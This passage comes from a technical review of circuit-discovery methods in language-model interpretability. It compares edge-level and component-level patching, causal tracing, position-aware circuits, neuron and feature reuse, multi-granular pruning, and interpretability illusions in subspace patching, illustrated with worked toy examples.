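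The study covers one family of models and three samples per condition. Extracting more circuits would have required a lot of computation, since the search and its calibration took about 736 hours of GPU time. The search also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, which could make circuits seem more interchangeable than they are.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

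Testing by connection gave a higher score than testing by component in the IOI study, but a lower one in the copying study. Differences in edge-patching software probably don't explain this, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used the library that Miller and colleagues released. But their protocols differ in several other ways.

| | IOI study | Copying study |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers tested | A hand-found circuit that includes heads opposing the answer | A core of edges common to five conditions |
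| Test by component | Ablate the nodes outside the circuit | Cut all edges from components that send no core edge |
| Replacement value | Mean or resample | Resample |
| Token positions | Those named in the circuit, or all | All |
| Measure | Percentage of the full model's logit difference | Percentage of prompts on which the right word ranks first |
| Level with the higher score | Edges | Components |

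Moving from components to edges always cuts more connections. The effect on the score depends on what those connections were doing. Return to the small graph and let

A = I, B = A, D = 0 and y = B + kA,

where y is the logit difference and I is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The edge A → y, which is not in the circuit, helps the right answer if k is positive and opposes it if k is negative.

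| Value of k | Full model | Source level | Edge level | Edge-level score as a percentage of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 67% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |

Both rows have the same circuit and the same edge-level output. Cutting A → y lowers the score when that edge helps the answer and doubles the logit difference when it opposes the answer.

Some heads in the IOI circuit could produce the second pattern. Head 10.7 suppresses a name the model is already predicting, so it responds to the name movers. Testing by component leaves the connections from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to head 10.7 intact. If the edge-level test cuts them, head 10.7 should suppress the correct name less, and the score should rise. This is only a possible explanation, because Miller and colleagues did not identify the connections responsible. The copying core has the opposite problem,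 since it lacks helpful edges that source-level evaluation restores.

The measures used add to the contrast. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it ignores the size of the margin. In the example above, y is positive in every test, so accuracy would be 100% throughout, while the logit difference shows both the loss and the excess. A copying circuit could therefore give the right word a larger margin than the full model does without being more accurate.

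The replacement value probably matters too, since changing it reversed which level scored higher for the Docstring circuit. Neither study varied all these factors on one circuit, so their relative importance is unknown. Neither result supports a general rule that one level gives higher scores. Only the edge-level test checks a claim that names particular edges. A score of 150% is as far from matching the model as a score of 50%.

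### What an accuracy of 0% establishes

Bayat Makou and colleagues also cut each copying circuit's edges and kept all the others. Accuracy fell to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases, and in the other six the model got one prompt right out of 225. This is strong evidence for their conclusion that the edges are necessary, when each circuit's edges are taken together.

As with the agreement circuits, this does not show that each edge is necessary, or even that any one edge is. In the four larger models, 52% to 79% of edges were missing from at least one of the three circuits for the same band, yet all three worked about equally well, so none of those edges can be necessary for that level of performance.

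Removing a circuit can also disable routes outside it. In the small graph with k = 0.5, the edge A → y contributes 0.5 to the output and lies outside the circuit. Cutting the circuit's edges leaves A → y in place but cuts I → A, so A computes its corrupted output. A → y then carries nothing useful, and the logit difference falls to 0. An accuracy of 0% after the circuit is removed therefore does not mean that the circuit contains every route the model uses.

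On the agreement task, removing those circuits left accuracy below 1%, although choosing between "is" and "are" at random would give 50%. The remaining model must therefore consistently favour the wrong verb. The cause could be the second noun in each prompt, whose number calls for the wrong verb, or the corrupted prompt, which replaces the subject. The copying result doesn't imply a similar bias, because a random guess from the whole vocabulary would almost never be right.

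An experimenter can test whether the damage is specific to the circuit by removing a random set of edges of the same size from the intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not clearly report this control. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same size, but they tested each set by keeping it and ablating everything else. They write in an appendix that random sets of equal size "also yield 0%", but do not make clear whether they kept or removed those sets.

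The missing control matters most for the smallest model. A random set of edges of the same size would include about 3% of the circuit's edges in Pythia-1.4B but about 31% in Pythia-70M, which could be enough to destroy the behaviour. A circuit running alone can be that fragile: in Pythia-160M, with the rest of the model already ablated, removing a random subset of the circuit's own edges lowered accuracy from 90% to 1%. The intact model may tolerate such losses better because it has other routes. Shi and colleagues' comparison with random removals partly supplies the missing control, but for different circuits, and the Docstring circuit did not pass it when the random edges came from the whole model.

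## Layers, token positions, neurons and features as units

Node patching and edge patching both require first deciding how large a node is. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat this as a choice that determines how fine-grained the results can be. A transformer has a few dozen nodes if each layer counts as one, but Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion if every neuron counts as one at each position of a 1,024-token prompt. When a component looks necessary, the task may not need most of its parts. Large effects from different parts can also cancel out, making the whole component look unnecessary.

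### Restoring a window of layers

Early work on factual recall used coarse units. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) retrieves facts about a subject.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again, so that it loses the answer.
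3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the clean state of one part of the model at one token. Measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

For MLP layers, researchers usually restore a window of neighbouring layers together. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, a window of three centred on layer ℓ covers layers ℓ − 1, ℓ and ℓ + 1. In their example, "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore up to ten layers at a time.

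Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, averaged across 1,000 facts, compared with 1.6 points for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers play a decisive role at that token. They also restored the state at each layer while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The lowest layers' states lost their effect, but the higher ones kept most of theirs, so the early states work mainly through later MLP layers.

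In GPT-J, a larger model, this path-level check changed the conclusion about attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that restoring the earliest attention layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect. But freezing the attention modules suggested that they were not an important route for recalling the fact, whereas freezing the MLP modules removed much of the effect.

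Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared restoring single MLP layers of GPT-2 XL with restoring windows of adjacent layers. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The peak for a window was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring its layers separately.

The excess is an interaction effect, but it can appear even when the layers don't work together. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, and each of two layers adds 2 to its logit relative to the others, which multiplies its odds by 7.4. Restoring either layer alone raises the probability by 0.6 percentage points, and restoring both raises it by 5.1. The joint effect is four times the sum of the separate effects, even though the layers' contributions to the logit add exactly.

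The clear peak around layer 16 also depends on the noise. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of factual prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, the peak largely disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects. They suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they received in training. In the IOI circuit, for example, duplicate token head 0.10 appears to harm the task under noise, although it helps on clean prompts.

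A peak at layer 15 in a windowed plot shows that the clean outputs of a group of layers can together restore part of the answer, but not that layer 15 can do so alone. Because causal tracing is a form of denoising, it also doesn't show that any layer in the window is necessary. Hase and colleagues later weakened the practical case for this kind of localisation by finding surprising differences between the layers that tracing picks out and the layers where editing a fact works.

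### Merging token positions

Automated searches often treat an edge as one unit across all token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this can produce an incorrect ranking of edges, using examples that each have three edges and two positions.

| Problem | Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
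| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| | C | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In both cases, edge A has the largest effect at a single position but the lowest total across positions. A search that ranks edges by their totals would drop A and keep edges with smaller effects at any single position. It would also keep each of those edges at every position, including positions where the edge has no effect.

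The total of 0 for edge A is still a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching A at both positions together. As in the cancelling network, the merged unit can be dispensable even when each of its parts has a large effect, so a total of 0 does not imply that the edge does nothing at position 1.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much merging token positions changes the ranking of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small. When they let positive and negative scores cancel across positions, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed from those in a ranking without cancellation. Using the same ranking method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. Summing an edge's absolute scores over positions, instead of taking the highest one, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

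Their remedy extends edge attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients. It scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions. An attention head at position t reads a key and a value from each earlier position t′. To score one of these connections, the method replaces only the key or the value from t′ with its corrupted version and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the task measure, as the original method does for other edges.

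This works directly only if every prompt has the same layout. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. In a sentence about how long something lasted, for example, the "Subject" span can contain "war" or the longer "Black Plague". The search then takes four steps.

1. Score every edge between the actual tokens of each prompt.
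2. Add up the scores of all edges that run between the same pair of components in the same pair of spans, and average the totals over prompts.
3. Choose a circuit from these span-level edges.
4. To test the circuit, convert each chosen edge back into all the token-level edges it stands for.

A language model can write the schema, but its choice of spans affects the circuit. On the greater-than task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first put all four digits of the start year in one span. When the researchers told it which tokens most influenced GPT-2 small, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human designer had done. This schema produced circuits about as faithful as those from the human-written one. Scores within a span are summed, so they can still cancel out.

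On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama-3-8B. Part of the reduction comes from how the study counts edges, since an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at all positions. The reduction is still meaningful because most of those copies were unnecessary. The main comparison measures only whether the circuit and the model rank the same token first, not by what margin.

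### Keeping the examples in a prompt separate

Merging positions can also hide a step of a computation. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a country whose capital the model should supply. An earlier circuit for Google's Gemma-2 2B had merged all the example inputs into one node and all the example outputs into another. Bakalova and colleagues kept each example separate.

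Their units were edges from one token position to another, each covering every layer and attention head. To cut an edge, they replaced the keys and values that the second position read from the first with those from a prompt of random words. Other positions reading from the first still received the clean keys and values.

The first circuit tested was a simple one in which the model processes each example independently and combines the results at the end of the prompt. This circuit kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. Adding connections between examples raised this to at least 90% on all five tasks with ten examples. A graph that merged the examples would not show these connections, because their edges would run from a node to itself.

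Whether a position matters also depends on the prompt. Removing the separators between and within the examples did little harm on the five ordinary tasks. A harder version of a task that changes present-tense verbs to the past tense included ambiguous examples, with verbs such as "put" that are the same in both tenses. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model scored 95% and the simple circuit scored 56%. The circuit needed connections through the separators to reach 89.9%.

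On these harder prompts, the researchers also changed the representations of each kind of example that the model could use at the end of the prompt. Replacing those of the ambiguous examples with representations from a prompt containing only ambiguous examples had little effect. Doing the same for the unambiguous examples greatly reduced accuracy, even though the replacements still came from valid examples of the task. The representations of unambiguous examples therefore need to carry information about the ambiguous examples around them. Patching all ten outputs together would have shown that they mattered, but not which ones.

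### Components recur across prompts, but neurons rarely do

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared large and small units directly. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. A node was either a component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) or a single MLP neuron.

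For each of 1,000 prompts, they ranked the nodes using EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit contained every node that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. They also tried another gradient method, relevance patching (RelP), and other cut-offs. With C_i as the circuit for prompt i and S as the task's circuit, they measured

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

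necessity = (accuracy without random nodes − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model.

Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity tests whether the circuit's components are jointly necessary, by measuring how much more damage comes from zero-ablating them together than from zero-ablating a random set from outside the circuit with the same size and mix of component types.

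Across models and tasks, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. RelP gave similar figures of 78.4% and 4.5%. In Gemma-2 2B, Li and Subramani also tested features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations using many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often hope that these directions correspond more closely to the model's concepts than its neurons do.

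| Unit in Gemma-2 2B | Number in the model | Reuse | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | 91% to 100% on every task | 0.47 on average, near zero on IOI and Boolean logic |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 0.61 to 1.03 on four tasks, near zero on IOI and Boolean logic |
| Features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 0.57 to 0.75 on four tasks, near zero on IOI and Boolean logic |

Most of the features' advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Larger autoencoders did not increase reuse.

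Prompts can share a component while sharing few of the neurons inside it. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons, and each prompt depends on a different 10. The block would appear in every prompt's circuit, and removing it would hurt the model's performance on every prompt. But no neuron would appear in half of the circuits, so a task circuit limited to neurons that meet that threshold would be empty, and removing it would have no effect.

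When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts, Gemma-2 2B still had 100% accuracy. When they removed the top 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. However, each prompt's top 10% contained more than 1,000 features, so some of the difference may come from removing more features.

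Whether components or neurons appear more necessary depends on the search method. Averaged over all five models, circuits found with EAP-IG had a necessity of 0.56 for components and 0.49 for neurons. With RelP, necessity was 0.11 for components and 0.50 for neurons. Mean ablation gave similar results. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

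The component results for Gemma-2 2B need particular caution. In a typical EAP-IG circuit for IOI, about 22 of the 24 components are MLP blocks. The whole model has only 26 MLP blocks, so too few remain outside the circuit to make a random set with the same mix of component types. The Boolean logic circuit shows near-zero necessity because the model is close to chance on that task and has little accuracy to lose.

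Components also tend to be necessary for many tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG component circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, and features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. A large drop in accuracy after removing one of these blocks shows that the model needs the block, but shows little about what the block does for a particular task.

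### Removing neurons from components that stay

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-2 small could perform a task across all its prompts without most of a component's neurons, which a prompt-by-prompt ranking can't show. They pruned units of several sizes at once. Like Edge Pruning, their method learns adjustable weights, called masks, but it applies them to attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and neurons instead of edges. Switching off a large unit also switches off everything inside it. Each head has 64 output dimensions, which the study calls attention neurons. The next table shows the proportion of parts removed from within the components that were kept, calculated from the study's layer-by-layer counts.

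| Task | Heads kept, out of 144 | Dimensions removed from those heads | MLP blocks kept, out of 12 | Hidden neurons removed from those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 33% | 12 | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name | 37 | 28% | 3 | 86% |
| Greater-than | 28 | 5% | 5 | 70% |

Pruning barely changed the task scores. On IOI, the logit difference was 3.18 before pruning and 3.20 afterwards. A search over whole components would have kept all the neurons in every retained block, although the greater-than task needed fewer than a third of them. The researchers removed the pruned neurons together, which is stronger evidence that the tasks don't need them than removing each one separately would be.

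The remaining neurons may not be necessary. The masks identify one set of units that works, and an earlier exhaustive test on small groups of neurons showed that different subsets can control the same answer. The same can hold for heads. The pruned IOI circuit has no active heads in layers 1 to 8, counting from 0, where Wang and colleagues found all of their previous token, induction and S-inhibition heads. Noising some of those heads individually in the intact model does considerable damage, but if the pruned circuit counts as sufficient, none of them is necessary for the logit difference.

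On IOI, though, the pruned model reproduces the full model's margin between the two names much better than its whole output distribution. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.61, compared with 0.006 on greater-than. The method also gives each removed unit its corrupted value, which may still contain information that helps the task.

### When a direction has more effect than the whole

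Besides individual neurons, an experimenter can patch any chosen direction in a component's output vector, replacing only the part of the vector that lies along it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a direction by training it to change the model's answer when patched. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) argue that the patch can create a route that the network does not normally use, so a large effect does not prove that the direction carries the relevant information.

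They illustrate this with a network of three neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x

y = 2h2 + h3

The variable x is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output depends on x only through h3. Neuron h1 responds to the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron h2 is connected to the output but never responds to the input, so its pathway is dormant.

| What the experimenter patches | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Drop in y |
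|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction h1 + h2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction h1 − h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| h1 and h2 entirely | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching along h1 + h2 sets the sum of the two neurons to its corrupted value of 0 but leaves their difference at 1. This forces h2 to −0.5, a value it never takes on a real input, and the output falls just as it does when h3 is patched. Replacing both h1 and h2 completely has no effect, so an experimenter who saw only the result of patching their sum might wrongly conclude that these two neurons carry the signal.

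Makelov and colleagues propose checks for this illusion. An experimenter can remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch only what remains. An effect that survives is evidence against an illusion. In the toy network, only h2 remains, and patching it has no effect. The experimenter can also check whether the part that affects the output varies across ordinary inputs.

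Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. It can include intuitive and desirable explanations, they say, so the tests can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but acknowledge that the examples advanced the field.

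Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. This test doesn't require deciding which pathways are dormant. They prove that if an experimenter divides a state into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the two directions separately has effects of 1 and −1, which add up to the effect of 0 from patching both neurons together.

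The same pattern appears in one of Makelov and colleagues' IOI results. Patching a direction in an MLP block lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole block raised it by 8%. If the effects added, patching the rest of the block would raise the logit difference by about 55%. On this evidence, the block is not individually necessary, even though patching the direction alone has a large effect.

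Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to the training objective. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger change in the answer, so it favours directions whose effects the rest of the state would oppose. They changed only the objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. At the last state before the output, this brought the learned effects close to that target across fourteen models. It also removed most of the excess inside the network. These results support Wu and colleagues' emphasis on training and the warning that a large effect is not enough to show that the network uses a direction.

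### What a necessary head implies about its parts

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, divided one necessary head, which allows this comparison. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and measured the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong verb forms. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Using DAS, they found one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that carries most of this signal.

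| What the researchers mean-ablated | Reduction in the preference for the right verb |
|---|---|
| The whole head | 67% |
| The learned direction | 70.9% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% |

The effects of the direction and the remainder sum to 66.4%, close to the 67% for the whole head. The direction's effect is only slightly larger than the whole head's, and removing everything else in the head slightly improves agreement. This is good evidence that the head is necessary because of one dimension and that the other 255 are dispensable for this task.

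Testing the head's output coordinates one at a time might not have revealed this. If a direction were spread evenly over all 256 coordinates and their effects added, ablating any one coordinate would reduce the preference by less than 0.3%. Each coordinate would therefore look unnecessary, even though together they carry the signal.

The important neurons around the head were similarly sparse. Ablating the head together with 18 selected MLP neurons reduced the preference by 78%. Ablating it together with all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions under study, about 6,000 times as many, reduced it by 83%. Some of the 18 neurons make the right verb form less likely, so a neuron can be part of the circuit without helping the model choose correctly.

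These neurons also stayed important for longer during training than the head did. Early on, the model relied mainly on two heads in layer 15, and head 7 in layer 13 took over later. Yao and colleagues found 21 important neurons at training step 18,000. All 21 were already in a larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set found at the end of training. Li and Subramani found low reuse, but they chose a separate circuit for each prompt, while Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their average effect over sentences of one type.

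Calling a single head necessary therefore means that its parts are jointly necessary, so the model loses something when all of the head's output changes together. The loss may come from one direction, as in Pythia-1B, or from several parts that can replace one another, none of which is necessary alone. To attribute the head's necessity to one part, an experimenter has to ablate that part and then, separately, the rest of the head.
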